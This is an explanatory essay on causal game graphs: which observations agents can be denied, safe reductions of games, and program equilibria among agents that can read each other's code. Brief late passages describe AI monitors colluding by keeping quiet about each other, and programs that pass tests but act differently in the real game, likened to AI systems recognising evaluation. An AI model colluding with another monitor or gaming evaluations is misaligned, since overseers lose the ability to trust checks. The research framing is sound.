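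Hiding grades instead of education is not incentive invariant. It doesn't change the dependences between the two agents, but neither agent needs to know how grades are determined any more.

Incentive invariance concerns only the graph, so it doesn't guarantee that agents will behave as before. With the high and low grades described above, cut b happens to leave the equilibrium payoffs unchanged. Workers who know they are lazy never go to university, so every graduate has high grades and the firm doesn't need to see the degree. If grades were almost random, the firm would learn almost nothing from them. After cut b, it would hire everyone whatever the worker's policy was, even though the graph would still have an arrow from the worker's rule to the firm's.

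### An exact search

The following procedure finds the smallest set of information edges to cut:

1. List the edges that the designer is able to cut and the dependences that must be absent afterwards.
2. Go through the possible sets of cuts in order of size, starting with no cuts.
3. For each set, delete its edges from the original graph and update what each agent observes.
4. Run the chosen test for each unwanted dependence, and stop at the first set that leaves none of them.

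If withholding some observations is less desirable than withholding others, the designer can give each observation a weight and test the sets in order of total weight instead of size. The answer is exact because the tests are sound and complete.

Each test is fast, but the number of sets doubles with every additional edge. Twenty edges give about a million sets, and 40 give about a trillion. The search is still manageable if a small set works, since there are only 1,351 sets of at most three cuts for 20 edges and 10,701 for 40. Showing that no set works can take much longer.

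One way to shorten the search is to group the possible sets of cuts by what the target agent still sees. For each group, the designer first makes all the available cuts elsewhere. These cuts can't open a path for the target agent, so if its dependence survives all of them, it will survive any smaller selection of them. In the game with grades, a firm that sees only grades still depends on the worker after cut a, so we can discard that case. This test covers only the target agent's dependence, so the designer must still check the other agents.

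The search doesn't predict what the agents will do after the cuts. Mishra and colleagues give an algorithm that does, but it has to find the game's equilibria, and they describe it as intractable in general.

### How hard is the problem?

Best-response reachability allows a much faster method than trying every set. Agent A's rule is relevant to agent B's exactly when a forward route along the arrows leads from A's action to one of B's payoffs that B's decision affects. If B sees anything that A's action affects, a forward route runs through that observation and B's decision to the payoff. Otherwise, every collider that A's action could reach is closed, so only a forward route to the payoff can make A's rule relevant.

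The designer therefore needs to find the fewest information edges whose removal blocks every forward route to those payoffs. This is the *minimum cut* problem, which standard algorithms solve quickly even on large graphs. Giving all other edges infinite capacity ensures that the algorithm never cuts them. The method assumes that B's decision directly affects the payoffs in question. Otherwise, a cut elsewhere could change which payoffs count. In the game with grades, one route runs from University straight to Hire and another through Grades, so the designer must make cuts b and c. Cut a doesn't help because its edge leads into University, not out of it.

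This shortcut isn't available under s-reachability, where an observation can close a forward route and open a path through a collider. The minimum hitting set problem is NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. A game can also have exponentially many paths, so even listing them may take too long.

But the general result doesn't show that this special case is hard, because lists that come from paths in a graph are not arbitrary. Minimum cut is also a hitting set problem, and this structure makes it easy. Neither Mishra and colleagues nor Fox proves how hard it is to find a minimum intervention set. Their work also doesn't settle how hard it is to find the fewest information edges to cut under s-reachability, where a cut can change what the target agent observes.

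Results on related problems are mixed. *An Algorithm for Finding Minimum d-Separating Sets in Belief Networks* (2013) shows how to find the smallest set of variables that must be observed to d-separate two given sets. The algorithm keeps only the two given sets and everything upstream of them, links any two variables that share an effect, and ignores the directions of the arrows. This reduces the task to separating two parts of an undirected graph, for which fast algorithms exist. But a game designer usually has the opposite aim of letting the agent keep as many of its observations as possible.

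An additional requirement can make even that problem hard. According to *Separators and Adjustment Sets in Causal Graphs* (2018), it is NP-complete to decide whether some d-separating set includes certain required variables and still has no member that one could drop. (NP-complete problems are NP-hard problems whose proposed solutions are quick to check.)

*Causal Effect Identification in Uncertain Causal Networks* (2022) studies removing arrows from a causal graph, which is closer to what a designer does. The problem is to find the set of arrows with the lowest total weight whose removal makes it possible to calculate a given causal effect from observational data. The paper proves that this problem is NP-complete too. The proof doesn't carry over to strategic relevance because the goal is different, but it shows that choosing which arrows to remove can be hard.

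### Tests on larger games

Mishra and colleagues used only small teaching examples, and they say larger tests are an important next step. A year later, Vonk and colleagues analysed a deterrence game that also has just two agents. They compute the effect of intervening after the agents have settled on an equilibrium, so the agents don't adapt to the intervention.

*A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) appears to be the closest thing to a larger test since then. In it, Liu, Wang and colleagues study teams of programs that learn by trial and error. Without intervention, the team's relevance graph has a cycle. They give one agent an additional goal and a guidance signal, which a new variable processes before the agent decides. In their analysis, this removes the cycle. They predict that the programs should then be able to learn well independently,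 without the joint training that usually helps when agents depend on each other.

The tests used a simulated navigation task, where all agents move at once, and the cooperative card game Hanabi, where players take turns. In Hanabi, the agents also had the goal of following a convention that human players use. With the intervention, independent learners did about as well on the main task as jointly trained programs, and sometimes better in Hanabi. The results come from five runs with different random seeds.

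These results are indirect evidence for the prediction. The experiments measured the team's scores, not whether one agent's best policy still depended on another's, and guidance could raise scores for other reasons. In a comparison without the new variable, the agent still pursued the additional goal, but the team did worse on the main task. So the additional goal alone doesn't explain the improvement, though the comparison doesn't show that removing the cycle does. The intervention also adds information instead of withholding it, and the experiments didn't include a search for a minimum intervention set.

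## Which observations can agents lose without upsetting an equilibrium?

Most of the cuts so far removed information that was useful to an agent. Agents also observe things they don't need, and *Ignorable Information in Multi-Agent Scenarios* (Milch and Koller, 2008) shows how to find these on the graph. Milch and Koller wrote the paper in 2002, soon after introducing MAIDs, to make games easier to solve. An agent's policy has to cover every combination of things it might observe, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of observations.

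An observation can matter to an agent even if it has nothing to do with the agent's payoff, because another agent may be using it. This makes unnecessary observations harder to identify in a game than in a single-agent problem.

### The prettier sign

In one of Milch and Koller's examples, a film star and a robot each choose one of two restaurants without seeing the other's choice. The robot wants to eat where the star eats, and the star wants to avoid the robot. Let the star get a payoff of 1 if they eat apart and the robot get 1 if they eat together, with 0 otherwise. Before choosing, both see which restaurant has the prettier sign, though neither cares about signs.

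Suppose each restaurant is equally likely to have the prettier sign, and the robot always goes to the restaurant with the prettier one. If the star looks at the signs, he can avoid the robot every time. If he ignores them, he meets the robot half the time. The robot has the same problem if the star's choice depends on the signs, so neither can safely ignore them while the other might use them.

If the sign is hidden from both the star and the robot, the only equilibrium is for each to choose a restaurant at random with equal probability, which gives each an expected payoff of 1/2. Neither would gain from being the only one to see the sign again, because it was useful to each only when the other might use it, and the other's choice no longer depends on it.

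### Ignorable observations

Milch and Koller call an observation *ignorable* at a decision if the agent always has an optimal rule there that disregards it, whatever the other decision rules are and whatever numbers one puts on the graph. The test for this uses d-separation:

1. Count the decision as observed, along with everything the agent observes there except the observation in question.
2. Look for an open path from that observation to any of the agent's own utility variables downstream of the decision. If there is none, the observation is ignorable.

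The sign is not ignorable for the star because the path Sign → Robot's choice → Star's payoff is open. The same test also works for sets of observations. Each decision has a single largest set of ignorable observations, and one can drop the whole set at once.

For a single agent, an observation is ignorable if it has no *value of information*, meaning that it does not raise the agent's best expected payoff. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that recommends how many calories a user should eat. The program sees the user's step count, which is evidence of physical activity, and an estimate of walking distance based only on the step count. The estimate is ignorable because it adds no information beyond the step count.

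Everitt and colleagues prove that for an agent with one decision, an observation has positive value under some parameterisation if and only if there is an open path. They also point out that strategic relevance is a special case. If we draw A's decision rule as a variable, the rule is relevant to B when B could benefit from observing it.

### Safe reductions

A *reduction* of a game is the same game with some information edges removed. Every policy in the reduction is also possible in the original game, where the agent ignores the extra observations, and it leads to the same payoffs. But an equilibrium of the reduction may not be an equilibrium of the original, because an agent who regains an observation might do better by using it.

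Milch and Koller call a reduction *safe* if every Nash equilibrium of the reduced game is also a Nash equilibrium of the original game. A reduction of a graph is safe if this holds for every parameterisation.

Hiding the sign from both the star and the robot is safe, but hiding it only from the star is not. If the robot can still see it, there is an equilibrium in which the star picks a restaurant at random and the robot always goes to the one with the prettier sign. The star would deviate from this equilibrium if he could see the sign.

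Hiding degrees from the firm in the job market game isn't safe either. Suppose that going to university raises a hard-working worker's payoff by 1 instead of lowering it, and still lowers a lazy worker's payoff by 2. If the firm can't see degrees, the hard-working go to university, the lazy don't, and the firm hires everyone, for an expected payoff of 0.5. If it could see degrees, it would hire only graduates and expect 1.5. The graph is the same as in the original game, so we can't tell from the graph alone whether the firm would ignore degrees.

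### Removing edges or restoring them

Milch and Koller give two algorithms for finding safe reductions. The first extends a standard method for problems with one agent:

1. At each decision in turn, remove the edges from all ignorable observations.
2. Go through the decisions again until a full pass removes nothing.

Removing one edge can make other observations ignorable, so several passes may be necessary. In another of Milch and Koller's examples, the star no longer fears robots and only wants to eat at the restaurant with the better food. He doesn't know which one that is, but he sees where the robot goes before he chooses. The robot knows which restaurant has better food, but it still only wants to eat where the star eats. Both also see which restaurant has the prettier sign.

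The algorithm removes all four information edges from this game:

- The robot loses its knowledge of the food, which can't help it predict the star because the star doesn't have that knowledge.
- The star stops seeing the robot's choice, because it is no longer evidence about the food. He also loses sight of the sign, which could only have helped him interpret the robot's choice.
- The robot loses sight of the sign, because the star no longer sees it.

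In the game where the star avoids the robot, this algorithm gets stuck. Neither agent can ignore the sign while the other sees it, so no edge is ignorable. The second algorithm starts from the other end:

1. Remove every information edge.
2. At each decision in turn, consider giving back all the observations that the agent had in the original game. Restore those that would not be ignorable.
3. Go through the decisions again until a full pass restores nothing.

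When neither agent sees the sign, letting only one of them see it doesn't help that agent, so the second algorithm leaves both edges out.

In the job market game, neither algorithm removes any observations. Even if nobody sees degrees, workers need to know their temperament because it affects their payoff from going to university. Once their choice can depend on temperament, a degree is evidence of temperament that the firm can use.

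The two algorithms can give different results only if the relevance graph has a cycle, as it does for the star and the robot. Without a cycle, no two agents each need an observation only because the other might use it. When the results differ, both are reductions that neither algorithm would change by removing or restoring an edge. Among all such reductions, the first algorithm's result has the most edges and the second's has the fewest.

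The relevance graph also gives both algorithms an efficient order for processing the decisions, the same order used to solve the game. This works because changing what an agent observes at one decision can affect what is ignorable at another only if the first decision's rule is relevant to the second's. The algorithms need a single pass if the graph has no cycles; otherwise, they need to repeat passes only within each group of mutually dependent decisions.

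### A longer view of the road

Milch and Koller use an extended version of their road game to show that the second algorithm can save a lot of work. In this version, each landowner knows what their own plot is suited to and sees every building to the north on both sides of the road, not just the nearest ones.

Each owner builds a factory, a shopping mall or houses. An owner's payoff depends on their building, the suitability of the plot, and the buildings immediately to the north and south and across the road. Owners facing each other don't see each other's choice before building.

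An owner in row *k* sees 2(*k* − 1) buildings and the suitability of one plot. Each of these has three possible values, so the owner has to plan for 3²ᵏ⁻¹ situations, which is more than a billion in the tenth row.

The first algorithm can't remove any of these observations. Two owners who face each other see the same buildings to the north, and each wants to predict what the other will build. Neither can ignore a building many rows away if the other might respond to it, even though that building has no direct effect on either of them.

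The second algorithm starts with owners who see nothing. Suppose it goes from north to south and deals with the western owner in each row before the eastern one:

- In the first pass, every owner regains the suitability of their plot and, below the first row, the building directly to the north. Eastern owners also regain the building to the north-west, because the owner across the road now sees it and may respond to it.
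- In the second pass, western owners regain the building to the north-east, because the eastern owners now see it.
- In the third pass, nobody regains anything.

Owners do not observe buildings further north because no owner needs them to predict what anyone else will do. Each owner therefore observes at most three variables: the suitability of the plot and the two buildings in the row to the north. This gives at most 27 situations per owner, however long the road is. One can then solve the game pair by pair, as in the original version, in time proportional to the number of owners.

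### No added dependence

Hiding a leader's move from a follower can make the follower's best policy depend on the leader's decision rule. Milch and Koller prove that the reductions their algorithms find never add such a dependence, because every edge in the reduced game's relevance graph is also in the original game's.

Cutting an observation creates a dependence only if it opens a path through the withheld variable to the agent's payoff. If the path is open from that variable onwards, the observation would help the agent predict its payoff, so it wouldn't be ignorable. The leader's move isn't ignorable because it directly affects the follower's payoff.

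(The theorem matters for s-reachability. Under best-response reachability, no cut can add a dependence, because removing arrows can't create a forward route to a payoff.)

These reductions may also remove a dependence between policies. When the star wants good food and can see where the robot goes, he has to know the robot's rule to infer anything about the food from its choice. After the reduction he sees nothing, so his best policy no longer depends on the robot's. The robot's best policy still depends on his, because it wants to eat wherever he does.

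If the star wants to avoid the robot, hiding the sign removes neither dependence, because each agent's payoff still depends on the other's unseen choice. Unlike a minimum intervention set, these algorithms don't target a particular dependence. A designer who wants to remove a particular dependence may have to hide an observation that an agent needs.

### Agents that forget

Milch and Koller's proof that their reductions are safe requires every agent to have sufficient recall in the original game, meaning that the relevance graph of its own decision rules has no cycle. Suppose an agent could gain by deviating once its lost observations were restored. With sufficient recall, we can find its best deviation one decision at a time, starting with a decision to which none of its other rules is relevant. At each decision, some optimal rule doesn't use the lost observations. The agent could therefore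 have gained just as much by deviating in the reduced game, so the policies weren't an equilibrium there either.

An agent without sufficient recall may need to change two decisions at once. Milch and Koller illustrate this with a forgetful film star. He chooses a restaurant tonight, when he wants to avoid the robot, and again a week later, when he won't remember his first choice. He gets extra payoff for choosing the same restaurant both times. On both nights he knows which restaurant sponsored the winning youth baseball team, but the robot doesn't. Each restaurant is equally likely to be the sponsor.

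Using this knowledge on only one night doesn't help the star, so the second algorithm doesn't restore it on either night. Using it on both nights does help, because if he always goes to the sponsor's restaurant, his choices are consistent and the robot can't predict where he will be.

Milch and Koller are right that choosing at random every night is not an equilibrium of the original game, but wrong that it is the only equilibrium after the reduction. Suppose avoiding the robot is worth 1 to the star and consistency is worth 1/2. If both choose at random, the star expects 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4. He could instead plan to visit the first restaurant on both nights, which requires no memory of the earlier evening, and expect 1/2 + 1/2 = 1. But a robot that knew of this plan would go there too. The reduction therefore leaves no equilibrium in which the star randomises separately each night, so it satisfies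 the definition of safety trivially.

A simpler case does violate safety. A diner sees today which of two restaurants is better, but tomorrow he will remember only where he went today. Only tomorrow's meal affects his payoff, which is 1 at the better restaurant and 0 at the other. In the original game, he can get 1 by going to the better restaurant today and returning tomorrow.

When the second algorithm starts from no observations, it restores neither of his observations. He gains nothing today from knowing which restaurant is better if he won't remember his choice tomorrow, or tomorrow from remembering a choice he made without knowing which was better. He then has to guess, so his expected payoff is 1/2. Every policy is an equilibrium of the reduced game, but in the original game he would switch from any of them to the policy worth 1. The first algorithm avoids this mistake because each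 observation is useful while he still has the other.

Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023), in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, describe a game much like the forgetful star's. Alice and Bob play matching pennies, in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Bob has to submit his move in advance, then confirm it on the day of the game after forgetting it. He loses if his two moves disagree. This game also has no equilibrium in which Bob randomises separately at each decision.

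Fox and colleagues note that an equilibrium always exists if agents can randomise once at the start and then follow a complete plan. Bob can toss a coin to decide whether to play heads both times or tails both times. The baseball team's sponsor serves the same purpose for the film star, linking two decisions he would otherwise have to make independently.

If every agent has sufficient recall, the game has an equilibrium in which agents randomise independently at each decision. Milch and Koller's algorithms preserve sufficient recall because they add no edges to the relevance graph, so the reduced game still has such an equilibrium.

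### Losing the better equilibrium

A safe reduction doesn't introduce new equilibria, but it may remove some of the original game's. Milch and Koller found that it can even remove the one that is best for every agent.

In the earlier example, the star wants good food and can see where the robot goes. Suppose each restaurant is equally likely to have the better food. The star gets 1 for eating at the better one, and the robot gets 1 for eating with the star. The original game has an equilibrium in which the robot goes to the better restaurant and the star follows it, so both get 1.

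After the reduction, the star knows nothing about the food, so his expected payoff is 1/2 wherever he goes, half of what it was before. The robot's expected payoff is between 1/2 and 1, depending on how predictable the star is. If the star already knew that one particular restaurant was better nine times out of ten, he would lose only 0.1.

The first algorithm causes this loss in its first step, when it removes the robot's knowledge of the food. The definition of an ignorable observation permits this because it holds the star's policy fixed and considers only the robot's payoff. If the star follows the robot everywhere, the robot gets 1 wherever it goes, so it can choose at random without lowering its own payoff, and only the star is worse off. This can't happen in a problem with one agent, where dropping an ignorable observation leaves the best achievable payoff unchanged.

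Milch and Koller suggest a stricter definition that would also consider whether any other agent would mind if the agent observing something ignored it. One could try applying the d-separation test to every agent's payoffs, which would preserve the robot's knowledge of the food. But the two left the formal definition, and the kind of safety it would guarantee, to future work.

Antos and Pfeffer use a version of Milch and Koller's second algorithm in their method for simplifying games, and it also destroys a better equilibrium in one of their examples. An agent wins $10 for guessing whether a card is high, medium or low. Before the guess, a helper sees the card and gives the guesser an answer, and the helper wins $10 if the guess matches that answer. In one equilibrium, the helper names the true card and the guesser repeats it, so both always win. The simplification hides the card from the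 helper and the helper's answer from the guesser, who then wins only a third of the time if the three kinds of card are equally likely.

The simplification saves a lot of computation. The original game also has a player who sees the card and can lie about it. With ten helpers, its tree would have 531,441 endpoints, while the simplified game needs only eleven trees with nine endpoints each.

The second algorithm can destroy equilibria that the first preserves, because it also removes information that agents use only to coordinate. In a hiring game from Fox and colleagues, this information benefits both sides. An applicant, who is equally likely to be hard-working or lazy, sends one of two messages, and sending either one does not reduce the applicant's payoff. The firm gets 10 from hiring a hard-working applicant, 0 from hiring a lazy one and 6 from rejecting either. A job is worth 4 to a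 hard-working applicant and 6 to a lazy one. Without further information, the firm does best to reject everyone, so the applicant gets 0 and the firm gets 6.

Now a mediator secretly picks one of the messages as a password, tells it only to hard-working applicants, and advises the firm to hire anyone who sends it. Lazy applicants have to guess and are right half the time, so two-thirds of applicants who send the password are hard-working. Hiring them earns the firm 6.67 on average, more than rejecting them would. Overall, the applicant's expected payoff is 3.5 and the firm's is 6.5.

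If we draw this password in the graph as a chance variable that the firm sees, the first algorithm keeps every information edge. The second removes them all, because when nobody sees anything, neither the applicant nor the firm can benefit from regaining observations while the other still has none. The applicant's expected payoff falls back to 0 and the firm's to 6.

### Would the agents have used the information?

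Losing a better equilibrium matters more if agents would have reached it. According to Everitt and colleagues, the equilibria that remain after a reduction are likely to be *Markov perfect*, meaning agents' strategies depend only on information relevant to their payoffs. Some game theorists prefer these equilibria for their simplicity.

Thwaites and Smith (2017), in *A Graphical method for simplifying Bayesian Games*, use simplification to predict how rational players will choose. They assume *parsimony*, meaning that players disregard superfluous observations. If the game's structure is common knowledge, each player can work out what the others might pay attention to without knowing their exact payoffs.

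One example is a contest between a government department and the operator of a website that radicalises vulnerable people. The department must eventually decide whether to arrest a visitor to the site. If the operator has strengthened its ties with a radical group, 32 histories could have led to this decision. In the operator's simplified version of the game, the department needs to distinguish only two, according to what the operator last posted.

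This assumption may be reasonable for a program designed to ignore whatever doesn't affect its payoff, but Antos and Pfeffer say it is unclear whether people behave this way. A person in the robot's place might well go to the better restaurant even without a personal reason to.

A designer who wants the better equilibrium can instead give the robot an extra payoff, however small, for eating at the better restaurant. The robot could then no longer ignore information about the food, so both algorithms would preserve that information and the star's view of the robot's choice. If the star always followed the robot, the robot's only best response would be to go where the food is better.

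## What if agents can see each other's policies directly?

Cutting an information edge hides what another agent has done, but not the rule that agent uses to decide. Others may know that rule from a published policy, a contract or a program's source code. If they do, the game can change in ways its graph doesn't show.

### Moves and rules

Suppose Bob sends a robot to play rock-paper-scissors against Alice, and the robot picks each move with probability 1/3. *Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (Kovařík, Hammond and colleagues, 2024) uses this example to distinguish two things Alice might learn by examining the robot. Learning only its rule doesn't help her, because all three moves are equally likely. If she can also predict its random number generator, she knows which move it will make and wins every time.

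The firm in the job market has the opposite problem. It sees the worker's move, the degree, but needs to know the worker's policy to interpret it. Publishing that policy would give the firm this information, but the firm's best policy would still depend on the worker's.

An information edge means that an agent sees a move. An arrow from one agent's rule to another's in the mechanised graph shows a dependence, but not whether the second agent can see the first agent's rule and respond when it changes. We have to specify that separately.

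### Before or after the agents choose

Hammond and colleagues call a change to a game *pre-policy* if the agents know about it when they choose their policies, and *post-policy* if it comes after they have chosen. The university lottery was pre-policy when the firm knew about it and could adapt, and post-policy when the firm kept hiring only graduates.

Mishra and colleagues allow each agent to know about some changes to the game and not others. For example, a worker may have a second job offer that the firm doesn't know about, while the firm has a new hiring quota that the worker doesn't know about. We can analyse this by adding the offer and letting the worker choose a policy, then withdrawing the offer, adding the quota and letting the firm choose. Restoring the offer gives the game they actually play. Mishra and colleagues prove that a suitable sequence of changes and reversals exists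 for any division of knowledge among the agents.

The same method covers false beliefs. In one version of the prisoners example, the designer promises Alice a reward for staying silent but withdraws it before Bob chooses.

A commitment is also a change of this kind, because it fixes one agent's rule. Its effect depends on whether the other agents know about it when they choose their own rules.

### Commitments that the follower can see

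In the leader–follower game with a hidden move, the leader plays T, the follower plays L, and they get 2 and 1. Now suppose the leader can commit to playing T with probability *p* and show this rule to the follower, who still can't see the move. The follower plays R as long as *p* is below 2/3, the same threshold as before. The leader's expected payoff is then 4*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 + *p*.

| Leader's commitment | Follower sees the commitment? | Follower plays | Leader's payoff | Follower's payoff |
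|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | L | 2 | 1 |
| Always B | Yes | R | 3 | 2 |
| T or B with equal probability | Yes | R | 3.5 | 1 |
| T with probability 2/3 | Yes | R | 3⅔ | ⅔ |
| Always B | No | L | 1 | 0 |

At exactly 2/3 the follower is indifferent, and the leader gets 3⅔ only if the follower breaks the tie in the leader's favour. If the follower plays L, the leader gets 1⅔. A leader who doesn't want to rely on the tie-break can play T with probability 0.66 and expect 3.66.

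The last row of the table gives the leader 1 for a hidden commitment to B, while Mishra and colleagues' text gives 2. The follower doesn't know about the commitment, so it still plays L, and the paper's payoffs give the leader 1 for B against L. The paper's appendix also uses 1. The leader would get 2 by playing T, so a hidden commitment to B leaves it worse off than no commitment.

Seeing the leader's move helps the follower, but seeing only the leader's rule hurts it. The follower gets 1 when it sees neither. When it sees the move, the leader plays B and the follower gets 2. When it sees only the rule, the leader chooses the mixture that is best for itself, and the follower gets 2/3. If the rule were fixed, knowing it couldn't hurt the follower, but the leader chooses a different rule because the follower will know it.

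If the follower sees both the leader's rule and its move, it can ignore the rule and respond to the move alone. A leader that plays T with probability *p* then gets 2*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − *p*, so it does best to commit to B. Restoring the information edge therefore removes the leader's reason to randomise.

### Programs that read each other

Only the leader's rule was visible in that game. In 2004, Tennenholtz studied games in which every player's rule is visible to the others. Each player submits a program, which reads the other programs' code and then chooses an action. A *program equilibrium* is a set of programs in which no player would gain by submitting a different program.

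*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's solution to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Both prisoners submit the same program, which stays silent if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise confesses. With the prison terms used earlier, each prisoner serves one year. If Alice submits a different program, Bob's confesses. She then serves two years if hers also confesses and five if it stays silent. Neither prisoner can gain by switching programs, so mutual silence is an equilibrium. Two programs that always confess are also in equilibrium, and each prisoner then serves two years.

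Visible code allows many other equilibria. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates Tennenholtz's theorem that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could produce by randomising independently, provided each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them to. For the prisoners, this includes every outcome of independent randomisation in which neither expects to serve more than two years. A designer can therefore predict much less about what the programs will do when they can read each other.

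Hiding the code removes the equilibrium in which both stay silent. A program that has no information about its opponent can't base its action on the opponent's program, so both prisoners confess, as in the original game.

The designer doesn't have to hide everything. Suppose each program can see only which company wrote the other, and Bob's program stays silent if Alice's comes from a particular company. Alice can submit a program that always confesses, as long as that company wrote it, and Bob's program will still stay silent.

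*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) calls this an *undetectable deviation*. A player has undetectable deviations if they can always replace their program with one that looks the same to the opponent but takes any action they like. The paper proves that if both players can do this, the outcomes of program equilibria without randomisation are exactly those of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, only one player needs this ability. That player always gains by confessing, and the other then does better to confess too.

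If Bob can only test Alice's program on certain inputs, and can't read its code, she can submit one that passes the tests and confesses in the real game. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the concern that AI systems may recognise when someone is evaluating them.

### Less fragile programs

Tennenholtz's program cooperates only with exact copies of itself, so if two people write slightly different versions, both programs confess. Researchers have looked for programs that respond to what the other program does rather than how it is written.

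In one approach, a program called DupocBot confesses unless it can prove, within a length limit, that the other program will stay silent against it. When two copies meet, both find this proof and stay silent if the limit is high enough, even though each one's silence depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic. Cooper and colleagues point out that such proofs may be difficult or impossible when the other program is a large neural network.

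Their own approach builds on a program Oesterheld proposed, which runs the other program instead of proving things about it. With a small probability, say 5%, it stays silent immediately. Otherwise it simulates the other program and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one stays silent without simulating anything, and all the others copy it. Both prisoners therefore serve one year. A prisoner who always confesses against this program serves 1.9 years on average, so neither prisoner gains by switching to that strategy.

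With three players, each simulation would start two more and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by controlling the random numbers that the simulated programs receive, which limits how deep the simulations go. If all programs share a source of random numbers, the method can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could limit that player to. Without a shared source, simulation-based programs cannot sustain all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem.

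Programs can cooperate without full access to each other's code. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), each program receives only a number that measures how similar the two programs are. Duclaux and colleagues varied how much information programs had about each other in the prisoner's dilemma. Greater transparency increased both the amount of cooperation possible in equilibrium and the amount that emerged in an evolutionary model where more successful programs become more common. The researchers leave open whether greater transparency always makes more outcomes possible, since changing the information a program receives can also change how it behaves.

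A designer may want to prevent the agents from cooperating. Duclaux and colleagues discuss AI systems that people assign to check on each other. If each system would gain by reporting the other, but both do better if both keep quiet, their cooperation is collusion. Restricting what they know about each other's programs may then prevent it.

### Paying to look

*Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies games in which only one player can look at the other's program, and must pay to do so. In one example, Alice is deciding whether to trust an AI assistant from a company called Bobble with $100,000. If the assistant is honest, Alice and Bobble each make $25,000. If it steals, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gains $150,000. Bobble would steal from anyone who trusted it, so Alice walks away and neither gains anything.

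Now suppose Alice can pay $7,000 to simulate the assistant and find out what it will do. If she always paid, Bobble would always be honest, and she could save the fee by trusting it blindly. If she never paid, Bobble would steal. There is an equilibrium between these extremes:

- Bobble steals 7% of the time.
- Alice simulates the assistant 5/6 of the time and trusts it blindly otherwise.
- Alice expects $16,250 and Bobble expects $25,000.

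Simulating saves Alice $100,000 in 7% of cases, an average of $7,000, which is exactly the fee. If the fee were lower, Bobble would steal less often, but Alice would still simulate 5/6 of the time, because at that frequency Bobble gains nothing by stealing. The equilibrium in which Alice walks away also remains.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that in a broad class of games where lack of trust is the only obstacle to cooperation, simulation creates an equilibrium that is better for both players if it takes few enough resources. In other games, simulation can harm both. In one of their examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100, and one of them protects their share with a four-letter password. If the other could easily simulate the choice of password, they would steal the money, so the password's owner would refuse to start the business and both would miss out on 100.

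In these examples, simulation reveals the action itself. In a later paper, Kovařík and colleagues consider simulation that reveals only the rule for choosing it. This would protect the password, because knowing that someone chose it at random doesn't reveal it. But it removes the benefit of simulation in the basic trust game. In this version of the game, honesty pays each side $20,000, while Bob takes $100,000 from Alice if his robot steals.

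If Alice sees that the robot is honest with probability *r*, she should trust it as long as her expected profit, 20*r* − 100(1 − *r*), is above zero, which means *r* must be above 5/6. Bob can therefore reduce the robot's honesty to about 5/6 without losing her trust. But then her expected profit is about zero, which doesn't cover the cost of looking. So she doesn't look, Bob's robot steals, and she walks away as before.

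Alice does better if she can also trust the robot partially, which earns her $10,000 if it is honest and loses her $25,000 if it steals. She now prefers full trust only if *r* is above 75/85, or about 88%. Bob wants full trust, so he has a reason to keep *r* that high, and Alice then expects to make about $5,900, minus the cost of looking. In equilibrium, Bob sometimes submits a robot that always steals, and Alice sometimes trusts partially without looking, but both make a profit if looking is cheap enough.

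This works only because the robot can't tell how much Alice trusts it. Kovařík and colleagues prove that seeing the rule alone doesn't help in any game where the simulated player observes the other's move before acting. So if there were an information edge from Alice's choice to the robot's, seeing the robot's rule wouldn't help her.

### When a visible rule matters

We can use strategic relevance to tell when seeing another agent's policy is useful, provided that agent can't respond to ours. Suppose each agent decides once, and A's policy isn't relevant to B's under s-reachability. Then B has a policy that is optimal whatever A does, so seeing A's policy doesn't help B. For example, after the designer hides degrees in the job market, the firm should hire everyone, and seeing the worker's policy wouldn't change that.

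If A's rule is relevant and B is unsure what it is, seeing it is valuable to B for some probabilities and payoffs. In an equilibrium where A doesn't randomise between rules, B already expects the right one, so seeing it tells B nothing new. This is why Alice has a reason to pay for a simulation only if Bobble sometimes steals.

The argument fails if A can see B's rule and respond to it. A best response assumes that the other agents' rules stay fixed, but here B's choice of rule can change A's. In the leader-follower game, the leader's best move was T whatever the follower did, yet the leader gained by committing to a rule that sometimes plays the move B.

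When both agents can see each other's policies, one agent's best policy can depend on the other's even if the relevance graph has no arrows. Suppose two neighbours can each clear a drain. Clearing it lowers the utility of the person who does it by 1 and raises the other neighbour's by 3. Each neighbour has two utility variables, one for the effort of their own work and one for the benefit of the other's. Neither sees what the other does.

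Each neighbour can affect only one of their own payoffs, the cost of their work, and no path leads from the other's rule to that cost. So neither rule is relevant to the other under s-reachability or best-response reachability. With these numbers, neither neighbour clears their drain, and both get 0.

Suppose the neighbours instead submit programs that can read each other. If both submit a program that clears the drain only for an exact copy of itself, each gets 3 − 1 = 2. A neighbour who switches to a program that never clears the drain gets 0. But if the other neighbour's program always clears the drain, the best response is a program that never does, which gets 3. Each neighbour's best program now depends on the other's, even though the payoffs haven't changed.

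The relevance test still works if we draw the new game. The decision is now which program to submit, and whether a drain gets cleared depends on both programs. Each neighbour's choice of program can therefore affect the benefit they receive, so the test includes that payoff and finds this path:

First neighbour's rule → First neighbour's program → First drain cleared → Second neighbour's benefit

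If the agents can see each other's rules, a designer can also check for this danger on the original graph by looking for forward routes from A's action to *any* of B's payoffs, not just those that B's decision affects. If there are none, nothing A does can change what B gets, so B has no reason to care how A responds to B's rule. With more than two agents, the designer has to check every agent that could respond.

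The prisoners and the neighbours both fail this check, but the firm passes once it can't see degrees. Going to university then affects only the worker's own payoff, so the firm's best policy is to hire everyone, even if both sides publish their policies.

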